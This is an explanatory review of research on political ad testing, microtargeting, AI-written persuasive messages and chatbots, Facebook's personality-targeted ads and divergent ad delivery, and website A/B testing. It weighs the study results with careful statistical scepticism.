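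Such a difference would be extremely hard to detect. Suppose Facebook ads won one net vote per $200, as Hewitt and colleagues assumed for ordinary advertising. The average person in the Facebook control group saw about $1.39 more presidential advertising for their own party than for the other, which would produce 0.7 net votes per 100 people. The study's standard error was about 1.1, so the study would usually have missed an effect of that size. If testing made the ads 50 percent more persuasive, it would add another 0.35. A study would need roughly 80 times as many participants to have a good chance of detecting that addition.

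A programme with an average effect of zero can also have effects that a campaign would pay for. If an ad raises turnout among one side's voters and lowers it among the other's, overall turnout may not change. Some ads are also considerably more persuasive than others in survey tests, so a programme's average effect is a poor guide to the effect of its best ad.

Even so, the small effects measured in the field limit how much testing can achieve in absolute terms. Doubling an effect of 0.13 points gives 0.26, and doubling the top of Kalla and Broockman's interval gives 1.1. The best estimates of the change in turnout from Acronym's programme are below half a point in both groups of leaners. A campaign that doubled Acronym's effects through testing would have done very well by industry standards, but more than 99 percent of its audience would still have behaved as they would have anyway.

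Less than that can decide a close race. Biden won Arizona, one of Acronym's five states, by about 10,500 votes, or 0.3 points. Testing gained the $5 million campaign more votes than that in Hewitt and colleagues' simulation, though the simulated gain shrinks in proportion if a vote costs more than $200.

Turnout is easier to study than persuasion because states record who voted, but ballots are secret. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) describes an experiment on 7.1 million people during the 2018 midterms, run with the non-profit Vote.org. Text messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points. The experiment also varied the wording and timing of the texts, and found that urging people to vote early led the same number of people to vote, but sooner. According to Katherine Haenschen, a co-author of the study, a text needs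 to mention Election Day and put some social pressure on the reader, for instance by noting that voting records are public. A campaign with a few million phone numbers could run a similar test of how its own messages affect turnout, but not of how well they persuade.

### AI-made ads and texts in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). About 90 percent of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detection software on the websites, emails and posts of 12,977 candidates from 2023 to 2025. They found that AI content rose significantly and that campaigns often failed to disclose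 it.

Much less is known about whether any of this won votes. No one appears to have published a randomized test of the midterms' AI-made ads with votes as the outcome. In October, when more than 200 AI-made commercials had been identified, Dale Leal (2026) wrote in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* that their electoral impact was yet to be seen. After the election, Javaid (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, that Republican strategists said campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. James Talarico, one of the candidates most often deepfaked, won the Senate race in Texas.

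This evidence does not fully support the headline. Republicans ran most of the AI ads and lost heavily across the country, but they might have lost just as heavily that year with ads made without AI. Without a control group, strategists cannot tell whether an ad helped in a race they lost.

FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such videos serve mainly to excite online influencers who already support the candidate, which can bring in money and followers, rather than to persuade voters. That would fit Allcott and colleagues' finding that donation requests outnumbered persuasive ads in 2020. Others worry about a backlash. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that left and right agree on distrusting AI, and that one candidate would probably have done better to rely on an opponent's real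 quotes.

AI texting is a newer practice, and most of the figures on it come from the companies that sell it. One of them, Convos, sends mass texts for a campaign, and anyone who replies can converse with a chatbot built from the candidate's website, past remarks and talking points (Deseret News, 2026). Ace Parsi, a Democrat running in West Virginia, has tried AI texting despite his doubts. He told CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) that he was "personally pretty against AI" but wanted voters to feel heard.

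OPB's *Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (2026) reports figures from another vendor, Vector Political. The company said that by July it had sent 2.5 million texts and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. It also said that 5 to 10 percent of people respond, and 10 to 20 percent of those exchange ten or more texts. These figures are consistent if many people received several texts, or if the company counts only longer exchanges as conversations. They measure engagement rather than persuasion, since a voter may argue with a bot for an hour for enjoyment.

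The randomized evidence comes from recruited participants. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to judge a description of a campaign contact. The description randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would make the contact and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people judged the chatbot less acceptable and more threatening to their freedom to make up their own minds, and they thought worse of the organization behind it. They objected in similar ways when the contact was openly meant to persuade. But the chatbot did not consistently make people less willing to take part. Nobody in the study talked to a chatbot, so the results cannot show whether voters would ignore a real text.

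Other experiments have had people talk to chatbots. AIhub reports on trials around the 2024 American, 2025 Canadian and 2025 Polish elections that assigned participants to a bot supporting one side, then measured their opinions and voting intentions. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) describes two survey experiments that estimated the cost of chatbot persuasion at $48 to $75 per voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, but also found that traditional methods currently scale better. Participants in such studies have already agreed to a conversation, whereas a campaign would have to send about a hundred texts to get one conversation at Vector Political's rate.

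## Tailoring political messages to the individual voter

A campaign that shows everyone its winning ad ignores the possibility that different voters respond best to different ads. Microtargeting uses data about people to choose a different message for each small group or person. It became notorious after the 2016 American election, when the public learned that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had used data from millions of Facebook users to target political ads. Nobody has established whether those ads worked, but later experiments give a better idea of how much personal data help persuasion.

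### When targeting beats the best single message

Suppose a campaign for a new railway has two messages, one about jobs and one about clean air, and its audience is half older people and half younger people. The table shows each message's persuasive effect in percentage points.

| | Older voters | Younger voters | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs message | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Clean-air message | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
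| Each group's better message | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |

An ordinary test would pick the jobs message, which is worth 2 points. Sending each group its better message is worth 2.5 points, or 25 percent more. The gain from targeting is 43 percent when the comparison is a message picked at random, which is worth 1.75 points. But part of that larger gain comes from using the weaker message less, which a campaign can do without knowing anything about individual voters.

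Targeting helps here only because the two groups respond best to different messages. If the clean-air message moved younger voters by only half a point, the jobs message would be best for everyone and targeting would not help, even though older voters would still be three times as easy to persuade.

The campaign also has to know which group each voter belongs to. If its data put voters in the right group 80 percent of the time, targeting is worth 2.2 points. If they do so less than about 67 percent of the time, targeting does worse than the jobs message alone. The campaign also has to learn which message suits each group. This takes more test subjects than finding the best message overall, because each group's result comes from only part of the sample.

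Some messages put off people outside the intended group. *Persuasive Political Targeting* (Druckman, 2023) reviews an experiment in which appeals to groups such as Latinos and born-again Christians gained almost nothing within those groups and lost support outside them. In another experiment, Spanish-language ads raised support for candidates among bilingual viewers but lowered it among people who spoke only English. If a misdirected message in the example lost a point instead of gaining one, targeting would beat a bland message worth 2 points to everyone only if the data were right at least 86 percent of the time.

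With perfect information, targeting could never do worse than the best single message, because a campaign could always send that message to everyone. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, therefore argues that it is more useful to ask which kind of personalization helps most, and by how much, than whether personalization can help.

### Choosing among ads already tested

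Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) tested this logic in *Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting*. According to MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think*, they first showed video ads to more than 23,000 people. Some ads supported the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and others concerned universal basic income. Each person watched one ad or, in the control group, read only basic information about the policy. A machine-learning model then used the responses to predict which ad would work best on a person, given characteristics such as age, party and moral values.

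In the second stage, the researchers randomly assigned more than 5,000 new people to a control group, an ad chosen at random, the ad that had done best overall, or the ad that the model picked for them. Druckman, who counts 26 messages, reports that the targeted ads' persuasive effect was roughly 70 percent larger than the best single ad's and 200 percent larger than the random ad's. If the random ad's effect is set at 1, the best single ad's was about 1.8 and the targeted ads' was 3. Ordinary message testing would therefore have captured about two fifths of the total gain over a random ad, and the use of personal data added the rest.

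This is the strongest result in favour of political microtargeting, but the 70 percent is probably imprecise. With 5,000 people in four groups, the sampling error in each effect is likely to be around a point, which is large when the 70 percent is a ratio of two small effects. The advantage of targeting also varied substantially between the two policies. Druckman reports that in a second study, where the ads covered many issues instead of one, targeting did no better than the best single ad. David Rand, one of the researchers, told MIT News that targeting is often a good idea but "clearly not mind control".

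Targeting people on one characteristic worked as well as targeting them on as many as four. Perhaps a single trait captures most of the differences that matter, but there may also have been too little test data to detect a benefit from adding more. Dividing 23,000 people among 26 ads leaves fewer than 900 viewers per ad. Four yes-or-no traits would split those viewers into 16 types of about 55 people each, and on a yes-or-no question the average for 55 people has a sampling error of nearly 7 percentage points. Machine-learning models reduce this problem by looking for patterns that several types share, but they can't eliminate it.

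A campaign with far more test subjects might gain more from using extra traits. Rand points out that such data are hard to get in politics. When Facebook targets ads for a product, it can see who bought it and keep improving its targeting, while a campaign rarely learns how anyone voted.

*Does Microtargeting Work?* (Jacobs-Harukawa, 2021) used a similar method during the 2020 presidential race. An algorithm picked one of five anti-Biden ads for each participant, while the comparison group saw one of the five at random. Targeting made no difference on average, but it had an effect of 7.1 to 8.7 points among politically unaligned people who had not yet voted. Campaigns most want to reach these people, so the result is interesting, but it comes from a subgroup and is far larger than most ad effects. Some of the effect might also have come from avoiding the weaker ads rather than from tailoring.

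In the British study *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) tested targeting against a stronger alternative, a broad message that was itself optimized. They built messages about climate policy from seven components, such as an opening about jobs or energy security and a pledge on transport. In March 2025, they asked a nationally representative sample to choose between pairs of randomly assembled messages. They then combined the most popular version of each component into one broad message, and trained a model on the same choices to assemble a message for each individual in a new sample.

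The broad message raised support for net zero policies from 42 percent in the control group to 52 percent. The individually targeted messages outperformed the broad message only among people who already favoured climate action. Messages that the model predicted a person would dislike reduced support by more than well-matched messages raised it, so the technique may be more useful for putting people off a policy than for winning them over.

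Sorace and colleagues probably got a different result from Tappin and colleagues partly because they trained their model on which messages people preferred, while Tappin and colleagues trained theirs on how much each ad had changed opinions. People may prefer a message because they already agree with it.

### Messages written for one reader

A campaign that targets this way can only choose among messages it has already made, whereas a language model can write a new one for every reader. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4, then the leading public model, do this live in an experiment with 8,587 Americans. Participants first reported ten facts about themselves, including their age, religion, occupation, party and interest in politics. The software passed between one and nine of these facts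 to GPT-4 and asked for about 200 words that would persuade such a person to take a particular position. It also instructed GPT-4 to suit its arguments, tone and style to the reader without revealing that it had any information about them.

Other participants read a message that GPT-4 wrote without personal data, or one tailored to false data. A control group read nothing. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion compared with the control group.

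| Issue | No targeting | Correct targeting | Wrong targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 6.37 | 8.02 | 8.03 |
| Sanctions on China | 11.94 | 7.29 | 4.21 |
| Support for NATO | 8.37 | 5.62 | 0.96 |
| Renewable energy | 1.07 | 0.41 | 0.14 |
| Weighted average | 6.20 | 4.83 | 3.12 |

On average, correctly targeted messages did 1.4 points worse than untargeted ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226). That P value implies a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly −3.6 to +0.9 points, so personal data gave GPT-4 at most a small advantage. A 70 percent advantage, like the one in Tappin and colleagues' first study, would have been more than 4 points. Each additional fact about the reader added a statistically insignificant 0.13 points, and no kind of fact was more useful than another.

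On China and NATO, the targeted messages were clearly less persuasive than the untargeted ones. GPT-4 could have ignored the personal data and made the same general case, so the instruction to tailor probably drew it away from its best arguments. On NATO, correctly targeted messages still beat wrongly targeted ones by 4.7 points. An experiment that compared only those two groups would have found a large benefit from targeting, even though the untargeted messages worked better than either.

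Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three explanations. The best arguments on these issues may appeal to everyone. GPT-4 may also have misrepresented what particular groups believe. Or its training on human feedback may have pushed it towards each group's most common opinion, so that its messages relied on stereotypes. GPT-4 also had much less information than Tappin and colleagues' model, since it was given facts about its readers but no data on how similar people had responded to any message.

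The experiment tested only one model and one way of prompting it. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts agreed with two critics that the result does not show that AI personalization is ineffective, and they expect other experiments to find advantages. But in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues also found no clear advantage for customized messages over a single generic one. Letting people interact with the model was not clearly more persuasive than the generic message either. The AI-written messages moved opinions by 2.5 to 4 points.

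### Matching ads to personality

In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reached a more positive conclusion about tailoring ads to personality. They focused on openness to experience, or how much a person prefers novelty to the familiar. In two studies, 440 and 804 British participants rated how persuasive they found ten real political ads from Facebook. A language model had scored each ad for how much it would appeal to open people.

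Ads that suited a reader's personality got higher ratings. Each standard deviation of mismatch between ad and reader lowered the rating by 0.07 or 0.08 on a five-point scale. In two further studies of about 800 people each, GPT-3 and ChatGPT rewrote ads to suit people high or low in openness. The effect was smaller in these studies, at 0.01 for GPT-3 (just short of statistical significance) and 0.03 for ChatGPT.

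Simchon and colleagues acknowledge that these effects are small but argue that they matter at scale. In their simulation, replacing a typical mismatch with a perfect match persuades an extra 2,490 people out of every 100,000, where "persuaded" means rating the ad above the middle of the scale. People can find an ad persuasive without changing their own opinion, and in a meta-analysis they cite, such ratings have a correlation of 0.41 with attitudes or intentions.

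The studies also compared ads that fit a reader well with ads that fit less well. This is closer to Hackenburg and Margetts' comparison of correct and wrong targeting than to a test against the best single ad. Stafford notes that the ads differed from one another in effectiveness far more than personalization changed any of them. A campaign would therefore gain more by switching from a mediocre ad to the best one than by matching mediocre ads to personalities.

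Telling people they are being targeted does not seem to cancel the persuasive benefit of targeting. In three studies, personality-matched political ads kept their advantage when a pop-up warned viewers about them (Carrella, Simchon and colleagues, 2025, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*).

### Debating an opponent who knows who you are

The largest benefit from giving an AI personal data appeared in a study of live debates, *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers assigned 900 people a topic, a side to argue and an opponent, either another participant or GPT-4. In half the debates, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5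 before and after about ten minutes of debate.

People who debated GPT-4 when it had their personal data had 81 percent higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards than people who debated a human without such data. When GPT-4 did not have the data, the odds were 22 percent higher than with those same humans, but this difference was not statistically significant. Having the data did not seem to make human debaters more persuasive.

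The 81 percent combines the effect of facing GPT-4 with the effect of the personal data. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the data isolates the data's effect, which was to raise the odds by about 49 percent (P = 0.04). Only about 150 people debated each version, and the P value implies a confidence interval from roughly 2 to 117 percent. In a study this small, only a large estimate can reach statistical significance, so the true benefit is probably smaller than 49 percent.

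How GPT-4 used the personal data is unclear, because its arguments were similar in length, tone and analytical style with and without the data. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, people tended to become more attached to the side they had been told to argue. Personal data may therefore have helped mainly by preventing this reaction. A voter who has not just spent ten minutes defending a position might not react this way.

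Hackenburg and Margetts had expected that personalization might matter more in conversation, where a model has more chances to use information about the person. Later and much larger chatbot experiments found that personalization added only 0.43 points. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons between AI and human persuaders and found no overall difference, but only one comparison, from Salvi and colleagues' study, involved personalization.

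### What personal data add

The main experiments differ in several ways at once:

| Study | People | Alternative to the tailored message | Outcome | Benefit of tailoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tappin and colleagues, first study | over 5,000, after tests on 23,000 | Best ad from the tests | Policy opinion | About 70% |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | 8,587 | Untargeted GPT-4 message | Policy opinion | None detected |
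| Simchon and colleagues | 440 to 804 per study | Ads that fit less well | Rated persuasiveness | 0.01 to 0.08 on a five-point scale |
| Salvi and colleagues | About 300 who debated GPT-4 | GPT-4 without personal data | Agreement after a debate | 49% higher odds |

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from what they compare tailored messages with. Personal data seem most reliably useful when the alternative is a badly matched message, and they often add little when the alternative is a strong general one. The exception is Tappin and colleagues' first study, where the model could draw on thousands of measured responses to the same ads. To beat a strong general message, a persuader probably needs data of that kind and an issue on which different people respond best to different arguments. Demographic facts alone are a poor substitute for such data.

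Language models may also reduce the value of targeting by improving the general message. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) found in one study that people chose AI-written product ads about as often as human-written ones when both matched their personality (51.1 against 48.9 percent). In the other study, the ads used general appeals such as authority and scarcity, and people chose the AI's version 59.1 percent of the time. AI had a clear advantage over human writers only in the general appeals, but the two studies used different ads, so they don't show that general appeals work better than personal ones.

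There is little evidence from real campaigns. Removing list-targeted ads from Facebook before the 2020 election had no clear effect on votes. In *The behavioural effects of individual-level message tailoring*, Metson ran an experiment on 9,293 people with a British pressure group during a petition campaign. The group randomly assigned people on its mailing list to receive no email, a standard email about the petition, an email tailored to them, or a tailored email that also told them about the tailoring. The tailored email gained no more signatures than the standard one, but the email that disclosed the tailoring gained substantially more. Metson thinks supporters took the tailoring as a sign that the organization was responsive to them. If so, instructing GPT-4 to hide what it knew may have removed a benefit of tailoring that has little to do with finding the right argument. But people on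 a pressure group's mailing list already support it, and undecided voters might find the same openness unsettling.

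## Personality-matched ads on Facebook and the trouble with platform tests

The best-known evidence for matching ads to personality comes from Facebook campaigns for a beauty retailer and two phone games, which reached about 3.7 million people. Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017) counted clicks, purchases and app installs instead of survey answers. In *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, they reported up to 40 percent more clicks and up to 50 percent more purchases when the ad suited the viewer's personality.

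### From likes to personality

Facebook let advertisers target people by what they had "liked", but not by personality. Matz and colleagues used data from myPersonality, an app that had collected millions of Facebook users' likes and their answers to a 100-question personality test. For each item, they averaged the personality scores of the users who liked it, then picked the items with the highest and lowest averages. For example, people who liked the science-fiction series *Stargate* tended to be introverted, while people who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

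The researchers therefore guessed each person's personality from a single like. They consider their results conservative because a fuller record of someone's likes predicts personality better.

In the first campaign, a British beauty retailer showed women ads written for introverts or extraverts, and each kind of ad ran to both kinds of audience. The second did the same for a crossword app, with openness to experience as the trait. The third had only one audience, fans of similar games, whose likes suggested they were introverted. It compared a puzzle game's standard ad, which promised "intense action", with a calmer one about winding down after a hard day. The rates below are calculated from the published counts.

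| Campaign | Outcome | Matched ad | Other ad | Relative gain | Extra per 100,000 people reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty retailer | Clicks | 0.33% | 0.33% | None | 0 |
| Beauty retailer | Purchases | 0.015% | 0.010% | 54% | 5 |
| Crossword app | Clicks | 1.52% | 1.11% | 37% | 413 |
| Crossword app | Installs | 0.66% | 0.51% | 30% | 154 |
| Puzzle game | Clicks | 0.73% | 0.56% | 30% | 170 |
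| Puzzle game | Installs | 0.37% | 0.32% | 15% | 50 |

The 54 percent gain amounts to one additional purchase for about every 19,000 women reached. It would still be useful to a retailer, since each purchase cost about £8 in advertising when the ad matched the audience and between £10 and £16 when it did not.

Most of these gains come from comparing matched ads with mismatched ones. The published counts also allow a comparison with the best single ad:

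| Audience | Ad for introverts | Ad for extraverts |
|---|---|---|
| Introverts, purchases per 100,000 | 15.9 | 8.1 |
| Extraverts, purchases per 100,000 | 11.4 | 14.4 |

With equal numbers of introverts and extraverts, showing everyone the ads for introverts would bring in 13.6 purchases per 100,000, and matching would bring in 15.1. That 11 percent gain depends entirely on a difference among extraverts that could easily be due to chance. In the crossword campaign, the ad for people low in openness got more installs from both audiences, so showing it to everyone would have done slightly better than matching. Clicks did follow the expected pattern, with each audience clicking more often on the ad designed for it.

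The puzzle game's calmer ad might simply have been a better ad. Further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that general appeal does not explain all of its advantage, but the campaign did not include an extraverted audience for comparison.

### Facebook chose the viewers

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised a more basic objection in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*. Matz and colleagues chose the audiences, but Facebook chose which members of each audience saw which ad. The ads ran as separate campaigns, and Facebook's software is designed to show each ad to the people most likely to respond to it. The introverts who saw the introverted ad were therefore not a random half of the introverts and may have been keener shoppers to begin with.

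Matz and colleagues replied that Facebook's optimization was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their original article gives this some support, because the advantage of matched ads held up after they controlled for age and, in the crossword campaign, for gender. The beauty ads' identical click rates are also evidence against the simplest version of the objection, since more interested users should have clicked more as well as bought more. But Facebook knows far more about its users than age and gender, and software that targeted likely buyers could raise purchases without raising clicks.

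Ads aimed at audiences in this way and delivered by Facebook sold more per person reached, but it is unknown how much of the difference came from matching the words to a personality. The data therefore do not establish that matching the message to the person raises purchases by half. A small benefit is plausible, because openness-matched political ads also had an advantage in the surveys by Carrella and colleagues, where the researchers controlled which ads each person saw.

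### How an algorithm can pick the winner

The same problem affects ad tests that have nothing to do with personality. Each time a user could see an ad, the platform runs an automatic auction. The winner depends on the advertisers' bids and on "relevance", which is largely the platform's prediction of how the user will respond to the ad. Two ads with different words or pictures therefore reach different kinds of people, even when the advertiser requests the same audience for both. Marketing researchers call this divergent delivery.

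Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, came across this problem while helping the city of Detroit recruit staff. They used Facebook's testing tool to compare 14 ads among people aged 18 to 40 living near the city, without restricting the audience by gender. Women made up 52.2 percent of the people who saw ads for domestic violence officers, which mostly pictured women, and 47.4 percent of those who saw ads for patrol officers, which showed a man in the foreground. The share of women differed even more between two public service announcements meant as neutral controls, at 57.0 and 50.8 percent.

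A gender imbalance of a few percentage points would be easy to correct for. But the platform also selects on traits it doesn't report, which can make one ad seem more persuasive when the two are equal. Suppose a landscaping firm tests an ad about attractive gardens against an ad about saving water. Nature lovers click on either ad 3 percent of the time, and everyone else clicks on either ad 1 percent of the time, so the two ads are equally persuasive. If the algorithm predicts that nature lovers will prefer the water ad and shows it mostly to them, that ad will get a higher click rate.

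| | Garden ad | Water ad |
|---|---|---|
| Nature lovers who see it | 3,000 | 7,000 |
| Their clicks, at 3% | 90 | 210 |
| Other people who see it | 7,000 | 3,000 |
| Their clicks, at 1% | 70 | 30 |
| Total clicks from 10,000 viewers | 160 (1.6%) | 240 (2.4%) |

The water ad appears to be 50 percent better. The gap of 80 clicks is easily statistically significant, since its sampling error is only about 20 clicks. A larger sample would make the firm even more confident in a false conclusion. If the firm then put the water ad on billboards, where no algorithm picks the audience, it would gain nothing.

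The better ad can even lose. Braun and Schwartz imagine an audience of "Poets" and "Quants" who see either a Words ad or a Numbers ad. In arbitrary units, the Words ad has an effect of 12 on Poets and 31 on Quants, while the Numbers ad has an effect of 8 and 29. Words is stronger with both groups. But Quants respond more to everything, and the algorithm sends them mostly the Numbers ad, so they make up 74 percent of its viewers and 42 percent of the viewers of the Words ad. The averages come out as follows:

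- Words: 0.58 × 12 + 0.42 × 31 ≈ 20
- Numbers: 0.26 × 8 + 0.74 × 29 ≈ 24

If both ads had reached the same mix of people, with 57 percent Quants, Words would have won by 23 to 20. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox. The experimenter could not detect it, because the platform reports only the averages.

Braun and Schwartz argue that reversals are more likely in a test than in a normal campaign, where the algorithm might stop showing a weak ad. In a test, the algorithm has to keep showing the weak ad, so it targets the people who respond best, and their responses make the ad look good.

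### What the platforms' testing tools fix

A split test, the platforms' version of an A/B test, randomly divides users so that each person is eligible for only one of the ads. This prevents a user from seeing both, which separate campaigns like those of Matz and colleagues could not guarantee. Divergent delivery still occurs because the test does not randomize which of the eligible users see each ad.

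Meta's Lift tests add a control group. The system picks users for an ad as usual, then withholds the ad from a random group of them. Comparing that group with the rest gives a sound estimate of the ad's effect on the kind of people it reached. But if an advertiser runs a Lift test for each of two ads, the difference between the two estimates still reflects both the ads' content and the system's choice of audience. The Detroit test had control groups of this kind, and its ads still reached different audiences.

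Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, provided the first large-scale measurements. Four of the five authors work for Meta, at least part-time, so they had access to data that outsiders lack, including the 72 numbers Meta's ad system uses to summarize each user. The fifth, Brett Gordon, co-wrote the 2018 critique of Matz and colleagues. The team compared the people in each arm of a test on 86 characteristics and counted how often the groups differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

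| Tests | Number of tests | Differences above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lift tests (ad against no ad) | 3,204 | 0.16% |
| All A/B tests | 181,890 | 22% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, aiming for conversions | Not given here | 14.4% |
| A/B tests with matched settings, aiming for awareness | 612 | 5.1% |
| A/B tests with the strictest settings | 3 | 0% |

Some of the 22 percent is deliberate, because advertisers often use A/B tests to compare different audiences or budgets. But imbalance remained even when both arms had the same audience, budget, bidding and goal. It was worst when the advertiser had asked for conversions, such as purchases, because the algorithm then selects most strongly for likely buyers.

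The strictest settings left little for the algorithm to decide. Each arm used a single still image and had awareness as its goal, and users saw the ad about once on average. Only three of the 181,890 tests met these criteria. A search of two further years found 17 more, and the overall pattern of differences was again consistent with chance. One of the researchers had also run a five-ad test with a similar design, only in the Facebook news feed. The ads received more than 1.8 million views, and the researchers detected no imbalance in the random 1 percent of views they analysed.

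In 2024, Braun and Schwartz called claims that the right settings could ensure balance "at best, conjecture". Experimenters now have settings that worked in about twenty tests, though hardly any advertisers use them. Burtch and colleagues do not promise that the settings eliminate the problem. They suggest that outsiders, who can see only the age and gender of their audiences, distrust a test if any difference in age or gender has a t-statistic above 1.5, which is stricter than the usual cutoff of 2. Passing that check does not guarantee balance on other traits.

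Meta has little reason to offer a way to turn off divergent delivery. Showing each ad to the people most likely to respond earns more for the platform and the advertiser, and a platform insider told Braun and Schwartz that disabling it for tests would take two to three years of engineering. Researchers still misdescribe what the testing tools do. Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues (2025) warn in *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests* that studies using these tools lack true random assignment of ads to consumers. The problem also affects research on opinions. *Ad-based social media interventions increase belief accuracy and generate pro-social opinions* reports signs that Meta did not distribute the study's ads at random, but the researchers had only aggregate data to check this with.

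An advertiser who wants to know which ad will sell more on Facebook can mostly ignore this problem, because the algorithm will also select the audience in the real campaign. The test is a fair guide to that campaign as long as the settings and the algorithm stay the same. But a 50 percent higher click rate in such a test doesn't show that the message is 50 percent more persuasive. One way to get around this is to randomize advertisers instead of users, as Meta did when it tested ad text written by AI.

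### What Cambridge Analytica claimed

Cambridge Analytica sold political clients a more ambitious version of the method that Matz and colleagues tested. In 2016, its chief executive, Alexander Nix, said publicly that the firm had a model to predict the personality of every adult in the United States. The firm claimed in its marketing to have 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans. Much of its Facebook data came from a personality quiz that also collected information about quiz-takers' friends, and Facebook estimated that this affected up to 87 million users.

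The UK Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, investigated the firm and reported to Parliament in October 2020. Denham concluded that its methods were mostly familiar and relied on widely available software, and that the boast about 5,000 pieces of data seemed exaggerated. The firm's models had some success with the people whose data they were trained on, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the predictions and worried about the gap between the sales pitch and the work. Denham's office was enforcing data protection law and did not try to measure whether the ads changed anyone's vote.

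No published experiment has measured that either. Company executives conceded to *The New York Times* in 2017 that they had not used personality profiles in Donald Trump's presidential campaign, the most famous supposed example. Matz and colleagues mention media reports that a 2016 campaign used such profiles to keep opponents' supporters from voting, but say it is uncertain whether the reports are true.

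Michal Kosinski, one of the researchers behind the Facebook campaigns, never worked for Cambridge Analytica. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, he said that psychological targeting is effective "as a tool of digital mass persuasion". His evidence came from ads for cosmetics and games, and a vote is probably harder to change than a small purchase. Hewitt and colleagues assume that a single political ad in the field has an effect of 0.015 percentage points. At that rate, even if personality matching made the ad 54 percent more effective, it would win only about one extra vote for every 12,000 viewers.

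## Thousands of tests on websites, headlines and fundraising emails

When a company tests its own web pages, its software assigns visitors to versions at random. This avoids the main problem with Facebook's ad tests, in which an advertising algorithm picks the audience for each ad. Researchers have collected thousands of web page tests, enough to check whether effects follow a bell curve or whether a few versions do far better than all the others.

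### What a typical website test gains

Berman and Van den Bulte (2022), in *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, analysed 4,964 effects from 2,766 experiments on Optimizely, a commercial platform for website tests. The effects averaged −0.001 standard units, with a standard deviation of 0.043. A standard unit is the standard deviation of the outcome among visitors, which is 30 percentage points on a page where 10 percent of them click. On that page, the average variation would barely change the click rate, and one a standard deviation better would raise it to about 11.3 percent. Part of the spread in effects is presumably sampling error.

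Berman and Van den Bulte estimate that about 70 percent of the effects were true nulls, meaning that the change made no difference. Among 1,000 variations, 700 would be nulls, and testing at the usual 5 percent significance level would flag about 35 of those by chance. They estimate that these false discoveries make up 18 to 25 percent of all significant results at that level, which implies 140 to 194 significant results per 1,000 variations. At the looser 10 percent level, the share rises to 28 to 37 percent.

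Stopping a test as soon as the result looks good makes false discoveries more common. Berman, Pekelis and colleagues (2018), in *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, found that about 73 percent of experimenters stopped a test just when a positive effect reached 90 percent confidence. Among the experiments affected, this raised the share of false discoveries from 33 to 40 percent. They also report that a lift (the relative improvement over the existing version) of 1.95 percent was larger than about three quarters of the lifts in their data.

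A reanalysis of the Optimizely tests provides tentative evidence of heavy tails, meaning that a few variations produce most of the gains. Basu and Berman (2024), in *Ranking by Lifts*, took one variation from each of about 2,700 experiments. At the 5 percent level, 324 of them beat the original page, but only 142 did so after a standard correction for multiple testing. Those 142 averaged a measured lift in clicks of 66 percent, while the other 182 averaged about 8 percent. About one in twenty of all the variations sampled thus accounted for 87 percent of the 324 winners' combined lift. These figures exaggerate the real gains, because selecting winners favors variations that did well by chance, and a relative lift can be enormous when hardly anyone clicked on the original.

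Companies with mature products see much smaller improvements. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026) report in *Power Analysis is Essential* that lifts are typically below 1 percent and rarely above 2 or 3. At Airbnb, 250 experiments on search results over a year and a half raised conversion by 6 percent in total, and the average successful experiment added 0.3 percent. In 1,001 tests from another testing platform, the median lift was 0.1 percent, but a minority of large results pulled the mean up to 2.1 percent.

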